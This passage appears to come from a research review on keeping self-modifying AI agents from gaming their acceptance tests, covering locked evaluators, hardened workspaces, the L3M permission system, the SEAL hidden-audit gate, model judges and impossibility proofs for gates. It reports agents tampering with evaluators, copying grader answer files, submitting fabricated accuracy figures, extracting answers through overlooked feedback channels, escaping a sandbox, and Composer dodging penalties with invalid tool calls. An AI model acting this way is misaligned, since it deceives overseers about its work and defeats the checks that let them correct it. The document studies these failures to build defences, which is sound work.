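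The scripted attacks confirm that each lock stops only the attack it was built for. When nobody told the agents to cheat, they still tampered with the evaluator in half of the runs where it was unlocked, and the reported scores were often well above the true ones. None of these runs produced a false score when the evaluator was locked. The logs showed no attempts to read the test data during training.

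These rates are a poor guide to current agents. The two models, TinyLlama and an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen, were already small and old when the study appeared, and any patch to the evaluation script counted as tampering, even a clumsy one. The study also used two agent designs equally often, so a rate of exactly one half could mean that one design always edited the script and the other never did. The study recorded no attempts to read test data, but its logging could miss reads made through a separate program.

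Locking the evaluator made these runs about 25% to 31% longer. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both locks together added about 2%, so most of the extra time came from repeated trusted evaluations as the agents worked.

### A hardened workspace

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested stronger models on longer tasks, such as cleaning data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, and speeding up a program. Every task could be solved without cheating. In the ordinary workspace, scoring scripts and other material for the grader were stored beside the task files, as they are in many public benchmarks. Thaman logged every command and file access and judged correctness and cheating separately, so a run could be correct and still count as an exploit.

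Two of the runs show why read access matters, since in both the model found a shortcut by reading files, without changing the scoring. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight steps. It instead found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures. This submission passed the visible checks but failed when the grader recomputed the results on hidden data.

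The hardened workspace gave the agent three folders. The agent could read but not change the task folder, which held only the inputs for the current step. It could write to an output folder, the only place the grader looked for a submission, and to a scratch folder, which the grader ignored. The grader ran outside the sandbox. Once the answer file was gone from the sandbox, o3 solved the log task honestly.

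Thaman also tested each type of protection alone:

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| File names or codes that change with each task instance | 5.2% |
| Verification of every intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Fewer readable files | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict rules for submissions | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 83.2% with no protective measures to 82.8% with all four. No single measure removed half of the exploits. The reductions in the exploit rate from each measure alone add up to 8.5 points, which is more than the original rate, so some exploits must have been preventable by more than one measure.

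This is the best evidence that restricting access can reduce cheating with little downside, but a self-modifying agent would have more chances to exploit the same workspace. If each proposal had an independent 0.8% chance of containing an exploit, 100 proposals would include at least one 55% of the time, and a gate that rewarded the exploit would pass it on to later versions of the agent.

The rate may also rise above 0.8% when tasks get harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with the same available shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and every model cheated more often. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, too small a change to be conclusive by itself, and o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. Honest progress similarly gets harder for a self-modifying agent as it runs out of easy improvements. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns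 as models find subtler exploits, and the automatic classifier may miss new kinds of exploits.

### L3M and tools the agent writes itself

Fixed folders suit an agent whose tools don't change, but a self-modifying agent also writes new tools, which might reach files that the old ones could not. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a system from Amazon that lets agents add tools without gaining any new access. The system is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

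Every L3M agent has a grant, which lists the folders, code branches and websites it may use. When the agent starts, the system creates a token for each permission in the grant, and any operation on files or the network requires the matching token. A human issues the first grant. An agent can create other agents but can't give them more access than it has, and it can't write its own grant.

The agent may edit its work, its tools and its own copy of its instructions. Only the system can write the log of the agent's actions, though the agent can read it through approved tools. The DGM's checker lacked this kind of record. The agent can neither read nor write the folder where the system keeps working copies of the grants.

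To add a tool, the agent writes a short Lean program that declares the kinds of access it needs. The system checks the program's form before compiling it, because compiling Lean code can run part of it. It then confirms that the program uses only the access it declared, and offers the tool to the agent only if the agent already has the necessary tokens. A tool that counts to-do comments in a source folder only needs to read files, so the agent can start using it at its next launch without asking anyone. A tool that fetches a web page without declaring network access won't compile.

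Lean has checked proofs of several of these rules, including the rule that no agent can issue a grant to itself. Each proof covers only one check. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together make the system secure, but they have not proved it. A human can also grant an agent an unrestricted shell, and the guarantees don't apply to what the agent does in it.

An agent could also get around the proofs by changing the theorems. L3M is a Lean program that an agent could be assigned to improve. A change that breaks one of the theorems will not build, but a change that also edits the theorem might. Suppose a theorem says that no file tool can leave the agent's folders. An agent could weaken it to cover only file names under 100 characters, then let the tools use longer names to reach files anywhere. The build would succeed, and every theorem in it would be true. Eisenach and colleagues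 warn that an agent could also weaken the guarantee by adding an assumption or changing the evaluator. Their remedy is to keep the specification and evaluation criteria under a separate grant and judge every candidate, including any assumptions its proofs use, against them.

In this example, a successful build is a proxy score, and weakening the theorem is tampering. A proof checker's value as a gate is limited by the statement it checks, just as Schmidhuber's machine was limited by its utility function. L3M has not been tested as a defence against shortcuts over many rounds of self-improvement, and Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gains from such a loop.

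### Leaks through permitted channels

An agent can't learn from its attempts unless the evaluator gives it some feedback. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents spent 12 or 24 hours building another agent for tasks such as mathematics, science questions and software repair. The builder worked in one container, and a second container held the answers, ran the submitted agent and returned its results on a set of development questions. A separate test set determined the final score. During the benchmark's development, GPT-5.3-Codex obtained the answers to a set of development questions through a feedback channel the designers had overlooked.

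In the main experiments, an auditing model flagged cheating in five of 117 runs, or about 4%, most of them by GPT-5.3-Codex. None of the five raised its score on the test set, and one, in mathematics, solved under 2% of the test problems, so the cheating did not inflate the published results. But if a self-modifying agent's gate used the development score, it would keep an edit that introduced this kind of cheating, because the development results would be excellent.

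Cheating was much more common when the researchers gave the builder no working access to the language model its agent depended on. The builder broke the rules in seven of eight such runs. The auditor and a human reviewer agreed on all eight, which is encouraging, but eight runs is a small test.

Lu and colleagues describe general barriers rather than a specific fix for the leaking channel. The answers stay in the evaluation container, and the builder receives only limited feedback. Evaluation on the test set requires a secret code, which the system adds to the builder's container only after the work ends. Calls to language models go through a proxy that enforces the quotas. After each run, the auditor inspects the code and logs.

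Claude Opus 4.7 added its own restriction to the best software-repair agent it built, a check that blocked edits to test files. The check is a sensible safeguard against accidents, but a self-modifying agent could rewrite the code that contains it. STOP's improvers dropped their written limits in this way.

Designers can also limit how much information the feedback can carry. Eisenach and colleagues use this idea to protect an agent from hostile web pages. A second agent reads the page and may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator that replied only "better", "same" or "worse" would reveal at most 127 bits over 80 rounds, while one that reported a pass or fail for each of 60 questions could reveal up to 60 bits in a single round. These limits hold only if nothing else, such as response time, carries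 information.

Less feedback also makes it harder for an honest agent to find its mistakes. This harm may be smaller than it seems, because in the Meta-Agent Challenge the number of times a builder called the evaluator was a poor predictor of how well its agent did on the test. The better builders tended to leave more time between calls. But this is only a correlation, and rationing feedback could still hurt agents that depend on it.

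The sandbox can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of an isolated environment to look for answers elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company is now creating more isolated sandboxes. A sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one, so developers running a self-improvement loop should not assume that the original sandbox will remain strong enough.

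### What narrow interfaces cost, and what they miss

Some restrictions remove tools that an agent needs. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in L3M on 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, with three attempts at each. With a shell and no review of its commands, the agent solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. Without a shell, using only tools whose effects the system could undo or had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. Eisenach and colleagues say the agent could still do about two thirds of the work, but successful attempts fell from 34 to 18, which is closer to half. Command-line tasks are especially hard without a shell, so the loss might be smaller on other kinds of tasks.

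Letting the agent write its own tools recovered little of the loss. Without them it solved 24.3% of the 37 tasks, a difference of one task. Claude Code, a commercial harness, solved 59.5% with all its permission checks turned off, although part of that gap is because nobody had yet tuned L3M.

Reviewing an agent's commands can sometimes replace a ban. When a second model reviewed each shell command, the agent solved about as many tasks as without review, but each attempt took roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more text to process. Thaman's workspace added much less overhead because the agents kept their normal shell and Python tools and lost access only to files they had no legitimate use for. Designers should therefore try restricting which files a tool can reach before removing the tool.

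For a self-modifying agent, the greater drawback of these limits may be that they prevent some improvements. Under the rules in the table above, the agent cannot change code that supplies evidence to the evaluator. This would have blocked version 114's edit, but also the legitimate edits in version 96's lineage that made invented tool use easier to detect. In L3M, when several agents share instructions, an agent can propose a new version on its own branch, and a human decides whether to publish it. The same procedure could apply to logging code, but a human would have to review every proposal.

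It is also hard to say how much interfaces contribute to the differences between existing systems, such as AFlow's low rate of findings in Wang and colleagues' audit.

Even perfect limits on what an agent can read and write don't fix mistakes in the scorer. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, reports that some candidates got high scores by returning an unexpected type of value. STOP's accuracy of over 1000% came from the same kind of scorer mistake.

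The scorer can also work exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing. Google Cloud warns about objectives that subtract a penalty for each broken rule. Suppose a scheduling program loses 10 points for every rule it breaks, but breaking one of them adds 12 points to the rest of its score. The program gains 2 points by breaking that rule, and file permissions cannot prevent it. Raising the penalty to 20 removes that incentive, but breaking another rule might add 25 points. *BenchShield* says its own method has the same limit, because an agent can respect every boundary and still exploit a weak criterion for success, and records of file access cannot show whether it did the intended task.

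## Tests the agent writes for itself and tests it cannot see

File permissions can protect a test only if somebody other than the agent has written one. For open-ended work, designers often have no such test and let the agent write its own. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes heuristic learning, in which a coding agent reads its failures, edits a program, adds tests and watches replays, so that the program improves while the model's weights stay the same. The tests are meant to keep later edits from undoing earlier gains, but the agent can rewrite the tests too.

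Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how far an agent's score on tests it wrote itself can differ from its performance in an evaluation it cannot see. They call this difference the verifier-deployment gap.

### Programs that pass their own tests

Each run started with a weak program for playing an Atari game and a first set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the program, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. With no acceptance gate, every submission replaced the previous one. The researchers also ran the programs in a hidden evaluation whose results the agent never saw. A program's final score was its average over 30 complete games. The hidden games differed slightly from the ones the agent knew, for example by sometimes repeating the player's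 last action.

Seven models each wrote programs for five games, for a total of 35 final programs. All of them scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.00 on its own tests in all five games, yet one lost every point in Pong and another scored zero in Seaquest, a submarine game. Its own tests therefore didn't show which of its programs worked.

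Six of the 15 failures were Pong programs that lost 21–0, slightly worse than random play, which scores −20.7 on average. Yet these programs had passed between 83% and 100% of their own tests.

The gap is not evidence of cheating, because a self-score is the share of tests passed, and a program can pass tests of simple things, such as whether the paddle moves, without playing well. The agent also could not test for changes to the game that it did not know about. But an acceptance gate that relied on the self-scores would still have approved losing programs.

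Guo and colleagues distinguish between failing to discover a good program and failing to keep one. An agent that never finds a way to return the ball in Pong has failed to discover one. In one run on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash twice found a good program but overwrote it instead of keeping it. Its real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.00. A gate can prevent this kind of loss, but it can't help an agent that never finds a good program.

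### Why stricter tests did not help

Guo and colleagues tested two possible remedies with six models on Breakout. One rule let the agent change its tests only to make them stricter, and the other required the program to beat a trivial baseline on the agent's own tests. With each rule, four of the six models ended with lower real scores than with no rule. The differences were often small and each average came from only three runs, so the rules may have done no harm, but they clearly did not close the gap.

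Stricter tests don't help if they cover the wrong cases. Suppose an agent tests its Breakout program only on balls that fall straight down. It can require the paddle to be within two pixels of the ball instead of five and still not check a ball that rebounds off a wall. Beating a trivial baseline is also too easy, since a program can lose most of its skill and still beat a paddle that stands still. Neither rule compares the new program with the one it would replace.

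### The limit on what a gate can infer

A gate can make two kinds of error. Let α be the probability that it rejects a good edit, meaning one that does not lower real performance, and β the probability that it accepts a bad one. Let P₊ be the distribution of everything visible to the agent when the edit is good, and P₋ the distribution when the edit is bad. Guo and colleagues show that any gate that uses only this evidence must satisfy

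α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if good and bad edits produce the same distribution of evidence and 1 if the evidence is always enough to tell them apart.

The gate accepts a good edit with probability 1 − α and a bad edit with probability β. Acceptance is an event, so these two probabilities can differ by at most TV. Therefore 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the inequality.

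For example, suppose the only evidence is whether all of the agent's tests pass, and they all pass for 95% of good edits and 90% of bad ones. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 95%. A gate that accepts every passing edit rejects 5% of the good ones and accepts 90% of the bad ones. A gate that rejects every edit blocks all the bad ones but also all the good ones. No rule based on these test results can get both error rates below 47.5%.

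If we add a hidden test that 80% of good edits and only 10% of bad edits pass, a gate that follows it rejects 20% of good edits and accepts 10% of bad ones. Its two error rates add up to 30%.

The inequality applies to any evidence, including a hidden test. Self-written tests may still be useful on some tasks, because TV may be large there. Only experiments can measure TV.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately tests written by agents judge solutions. For each of 222 tasks, they asked agents to write a program, called a verifier, that could pass or fail any proposed solution. They then ran each verifier on a hidden set of valid and invalid solutions. The best of the 19 models in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, wrote verifiers that rejected 32.6% of valid solutions and accepted 5.4% of invalid ones. These two error rates add up to 38%, compared with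 89% for the weakest model.

In VerifierBench, all 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, whereas nearly everything passed the tests that the Atari agents wrote for themselves. This may be because the Atari agents could adjust their tests until their own programs passed, while the VerifierBench agents judged solutions they had never seen.

Tests that an agent writes can reflect its own assumptions. One VerifierBench task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. An agent wrote a verifier that ruled out changes to one folder, although the task allowed them. The agent's trial solutions changed only files elsewhere, so its tests of the verifier passed, but the verifier rejected all four valid solutions in the hidden set. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing, because the agent checks that its verifier accepts the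 solution it had in mind but not whether it accepts other correct ones. Some agents never saw their verifier accept even one complete solution. In a task about a customer's credit card, the agent left a permitted tool off its list of allowed ones and used up its budget for running tests before it had seen the verifier accept anything complete, and that verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. In a self-modifying agent, such tests could block a better method simply because it works differently.

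How accurately an agent judges its own work also depends on the task. *S3Gym* (2026) had models play text-based games and predict the reward for each move, then compared the predictions with the hidden true rewards. In Snake, the models correctly predicted whether a move would earn anything 88% of the time, partly because most moves earned nothing. In a chess-like game that required tracking many pieces, they were right only 50% of the time. Models that judged their moves better did not improve more by the next evaluation (the correlation was about −0.01), but each evaluation used only three games, so random variation could have hidden a real link.

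### SEAL, line by line

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. "Exogenous" means that the evidence comes from outside the agent. The agent still writes tests and can use them for debugging, but they no longer decide which version survives. One round works as follows:

1. The system takes the current program and tests, along with the new program and tests that the agent has submitted.
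2. It makes basic validity checks. If the submission fails, the system rejects it and keeps the current version.
3. It runs the agent's new tests and logs the self-score, which plays no part in the decision.
4. It runs the current program on a hidden set of games, the audit, and calls the average score b.
5. It runs the new program on the same audit and calls the average score c.
6. It calculates the slack, δ = max(δ_min, ρ × |b|).
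7. It accepts the new program and tests if c ≥ b − δ. Otherwise, it restores the current program and tests.
8. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject".

The stricter-tests rule lacked the comparison in steps 4 to 7. A new program has to hold up against the one it would replace, on games the agent did not choose.

The slack allows for chance variation in scores. Without it, a new program exactly as good as the old one would fail about half the time. Suppose δ_min is 1 point and ρ is 10%. If the current program scores 20, the slack is 2 points and a new one needs at least 18. If the current program scores 4, the slack is the 1-point minimum and a new one needs at least 3. The formula uses the absolute value of b because scores can be negative, as they often are in Pong. Small losses can accumulate, however, because each accepted version becomes the next standard of comparison. Ten accepted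 edits that each lose 10% would leave about 35% of the original score.

Step 7 restores the tests as well as the program. If the system restored only the program, the agent would keep debugging with tests it had written to suit a version that failed the audit.

Because the audit returns only one bit per round, the agent can learn at most ten bits about it in ten rounds. A hidden test still becomes less reliable if a loop reuses it often enough. The audit is also separate from the hidden evaluation that measures real performance, so the researchers could check whether the audit was right.

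### Results on Breakout

The table shows average final scores in the hidden evaluation. Random play scores 1.7 and a human player 30.5.

| Model | No gate | Stricter tests only | Must beat a trivial baseline | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
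| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Like SEAL, the self-test gate keeps the old version when a new one fails, but it relies on the agent's own tests. SEAL beat the ungated loop for all six models and raised the average from 9.1 to 21.5. Doubao's best and worst SEAL runs were 52 points apart, but the average still rose without Doubao, from 7.1 to 18.8.

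The last column comes from a variant that used the same audit but showed the agent the numerical scores after a rejection. Five models did worse when the scores were shown, probably because the agent began to tune its program to the audit, and one did equally well. Even with the scores shown, five of the six models did better than with no gate.

SEAL also raised the final score in nine of 12 comparisons on other games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders). It made no difference in two and slightly lowered the score in one. In Pong, SEAL raised GPT-5.5's score from −21 to −6. DeepSeek and MiniMax stayed at −21 with or without it, which would make sense if they never found a program worth protecting.

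### How much came from keeping the old version

The Breakout comparison did not give every condition the same number of proposals, so some of SEAL's advantage could have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which four models made equal numbers of proposals.

| Gate | Final score | Loss from the best version found | Edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
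| Self-test gate that keeps the old version | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

SEAL gained 7.7 points over the ungated loop, and the self-test gate achieved 6.2 of them, or about 80%, without any outside evidence. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the old version. Adding the loss back to the final score gives the score of the best version each loop found, which averaged 14.6 points with no gate, 14.4 with the self-test gate and 15.8 with SEAL. All three loops found programs of similar quality, but the ungated loop replaced its best programs with worse ones. SEAL's remaining lead of 1.5 points came mostly from finding a slightly better program, and that difference could be luck in such a small sample.

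In the larger comparison, by contrast, the five models that finished with the self-test gate averaged 9.6, no better than the 9.8 they reached with no gate, while SEAL averaged 21.6. SEAL beat having no gate in both experiments, but the self-test gate's benefit differed between them. Testing a gate that rejected as many edits as the self-test gate, but at random, would help explain the difference by showing how much of the self-test gate's benefit came from its evidence and how much from making fewer changes.

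A hidden audit can also score the worse version higher. In a longer DeepSeek run, SEAL accepted two early edits and then rejected the next 19. The second accepted edit raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Most of the error came from the earlier program, which the audit had underrated by 4.9 points; its score for the later one was only 0.4 too high. SEAL kept the worse program for the rest of the run. The ungated DeepSeek run ended lower, at 12.2, but had reached 18.1 earlier.

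*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple bound for such errors. If a test measures every version to within ε of its real value, its estimate of an improvement can be wrong by up to 2ε. If ε is 3 points, an edit that really adds 5 points could look like a loss of 1, and only real changes larger than 6 points are sure to show up with the right sign. A test that is accurate only on average doesn't guarantee even this, because it can still be wrong about the two versions the gate has to compare.

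### Human reviewers

An audit is easy in an Atari game because the game provides a score. There may be no program that can measure the success of a research plan, or of a change meant to make code easier to maintain. In that case, a person or system other than the agent has to judge the result.

People can notice problems that tests do not cover. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an AI evaluation group, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes by AI agents. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. Their reasons ranged from poor style to changes that broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

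That adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. If the earlier merge decisions were correct, reviewers wrongly reject about a third of good edits. The maintainers often disagreed with those decisions only over finishing touches, since they rated the average human-written change as 90% of the way to being acceptable. A gate might give more consistent results if it tested whether an edit makes the agent worse rather than whether the edit is ready to merge.

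Reviewers also have limited time. A loop that makes 10 proposals in each of 80 rounds produces 800 edits, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research in which many AI-written code changes received no review, and people often steered the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. In another study it cites, of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

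*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that reviewers may also approve detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions of code changes without checking them. The warning comes from an analysis of a proposed review system, not an experiment, but it is especially relevant to a self-modifying agent, which can describe its own edits. Reviewers would be safer if they also saw test results and logs that the agent could not alter.

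### Another model as the judge

A second model can review every proposal at far lower cost. Separating the worker and reviewer roles can help even when the same model fills both. Vaid's Luna, for example, often copied cheats as a worker but almost never approved them as a reviewer. However, a reviewer model may favour work that resembles its own.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this with four families of open models. Judges compared pairs of answers but never assessed their own. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. In all four families, the judge from that family supported them more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

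In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that the judges could more easily predict text from their own model family. Adjusting for this reduced the measured favouritism by 61%, which suggests a partial explanation but does not prove that this predictability caused the bias.

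The size of the bias varies between models and tasks. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that all four judges favoured models from their own family when rating how agents handled complaints, but the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other three. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind among leading models.

A panel of judges from different companies seems like a natural solution, but it works only if the judges make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If k judges have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging their scores multiplies the variance of the error by

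(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

Averaging the scores of three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error variance to 0.85 of its original value, so the typical error shrinks by only 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, it would shrink by 32%. Adding more judges hardly helps when the correlation is high, because the variance can never fall below its original value multiplied by the correlation.

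Forecasting is a different task from judging code, so the correlation for a gate may be higher or lower. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. If that trend continues, a stronger judge will catch more mistakes, but the agent will also miss a growing share of the ones the judge misses.

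A model judge can also fail without anyone noticing. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that used one to decide whether a training dataset was varied enough. Because the judge always returned a score, the platform's developers had assumed it worked. When they tested it in 172 settings, they found it ignored half of its instructions. Designers can guard against this by testing a judge on examples with known answers, including deliberately bad ones, before letting it control a gate.

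When a model judge decides which changes a self-modifying agent keeps, the agent would also be under constant pressure to get better at earning high ratings from that judge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is an impression from use, not a measurement.

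### Waiting for the outcome

The remaining option is to check the results when people use the agent's work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that receive a single bit after each task, indicating whether the final state of a database was correct. In a real company, the equivalent might be a customer confirming that a problem is solved. Like SEAL's verdict, this signal comes from outside the agent and contains little detail.

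The coding-tool company Cursor uses outcomes on a large scale. It turns users' reactions into rewards and retrains its Composer model as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). This changes the model's weights rather than its harness, but it is still a loop of proposing, scoring and accepting. Before each release, the developers check the new version for regressions on a fixed set of tests. In a comparison conducted among real users, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

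Composer still found shortcuts. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and avoided a bad reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. In both cases the users' reactions were genuine, but the rules that turned them into rewards were flawed. The developers noticed the second problem when they saw how rarely Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

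Outcomes also take time to arrive. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, though each piece should be more informative because the user will be judging a finished result. Before that feedback arrives, an agent that rewrites itself quickly can build many more versions on top of a bad edit.

Early outcomes can also be misleading, because other people and programs adapt to the new version. *When Better Gets Worse* measured this in Leduc poker, a simplified card game. When opponents had one step to adapt, 2.5% of the changes that had looked like improvements turned out to be harmful. When opponents had eight steps, 51.7% did.

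Because real-world trials are slow and expensive, Wang, Yuan and colleagues propose running them where they are most likely to change the decision. Their method gives every candidate a quick test, estimates how wrong that test might be, and then chooses which candidates to try under realistic conditions. In a driving simulation with eight candidates, the version it chose fell short of the best one by 0.0055 points on average, compared with 0.0435 when the trials were spread evenly. The benefit was small in another poker game and unclear in a set of multi-agent games, so the method does not always justify its extra complexity. A simpler version would run a hidden test on every edit and reserve human review and live trials for edits whose scores are too close to decide on.

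## What an acceptance test can guarantee over many rounds

An acceptance test that is rarely wrong about a single edit can still be likely to make at least one mistake over many rounds. If the test accepts a useless edit 5% of the time and the agent proposes 100 useless edits, the chance of accepting at least one is over 99%. The Gödel machine avoids this problem by requiring a proof for every edit.

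### What the Gödel machine proves

Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that switching now beats keeping its current program, which would go on searching and might find a better replacement later. So if its axioms are consistent, the machine never makes a rewrite that it would have done better to postpone. A loop that accepts any gain in score has no such guarantee and can get stuck with a decent design that blocks a better one.

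The axioms have to describe how the hardware changes at each step, what resources each action uses, how the environment may respond, the initial program and what counts as utility. If they describe the environment wrongly, the proof guarantees nothing about the real one. Some proofs would be easy. For example, the machine might show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time needed to install the change, without calculating the exact utility with or without it. But nobody has axioms that describe how a new tool will change the behavior of a language model with billions of weights.

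Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would not find every improvement. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up improvements whose value it can't prove.

### A program that defeats its gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of automatic gate, which receives the code of the current program p and a candidate q and must always stop with an answer. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts every real improvement. They prove that no gate can be both when programs may run for any length of time.

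The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose a sound and complete gate exists, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Now let q be a program that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

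If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, which is a real improvement over p, so the gate is not complete. Therefore no gate can be both sound and complete.

To carry out step 1, q needs access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists for every gate, so a better gate doesn't help. The argument also works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

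Moser and colleagues show that a gate also cannot do the easier job of searching a list of proposals and returning one improvement whenever the list contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Their list begins with a candidate that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and every other entry is a copy of p. If the search picks the first candidate, it has picked a failure. If it doesn't, the first candidate is the only improvement on the list, and the search has missed it.

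Making the gate random does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right answer for every pair at least two thirds of the time. A deterministic program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips, compute the probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be sound and complete, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an agent to construct q, but q still exists, and an agent that sees enough of the gate's decisions may learn to predict them.

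### What the impossibility result leaves open

The theorem rules out only gates that are both sound and complete. A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. A gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, can be sound and still accept some edits, but it misses infinitely many improvements under the score used in the theorem. Proving that q improves on p requires proving that p never outputs 1. This may require proving that p runs forever, and no fixed proof system can prove that for every program that does.

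The theorem is also about the worst case, and ordinary edits are not like q. When a coding agent adds a retry step to its harness, for example, the step's behaviour doesn't depend on the gate's verdict. Experiments are needed to measure how often a gate errs on such edits, as they were for the verifiers in VerifierBench. The theorem also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, although people make mistakes too.

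Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by setting limits. Suppose each candidate may run for at most T steps, the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, and generating each proposal also has a time limit. The gate can then run everything and return a candidate with a better time-limited score whenever there is one. The trick with q fails because q would have to run the whole gate, which takes more than T steps, so q would run out of time and score 0.

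These guarantees apply only to the time-limited score, not to the true score. In the example below, a benchmark has six tasks and a timeout. The initial agent solves all six, but too slowly to earn any points. Each update makes the agent fast at one slow task and unable to solve another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
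| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and each decision is correct by the gate's own measure. Moser and colleagues prove that such a chain exists for any even number of tasks. Nothing in the chain refers to the gate or is meant to deceive it. The loss is in work that the benchmark doesn't count. A longer timeout would reveal this loss, so the researchers suggest keeping a short timeout for each round and occasionally retesting the agent with a much longer one.

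### How a hidden test wears out

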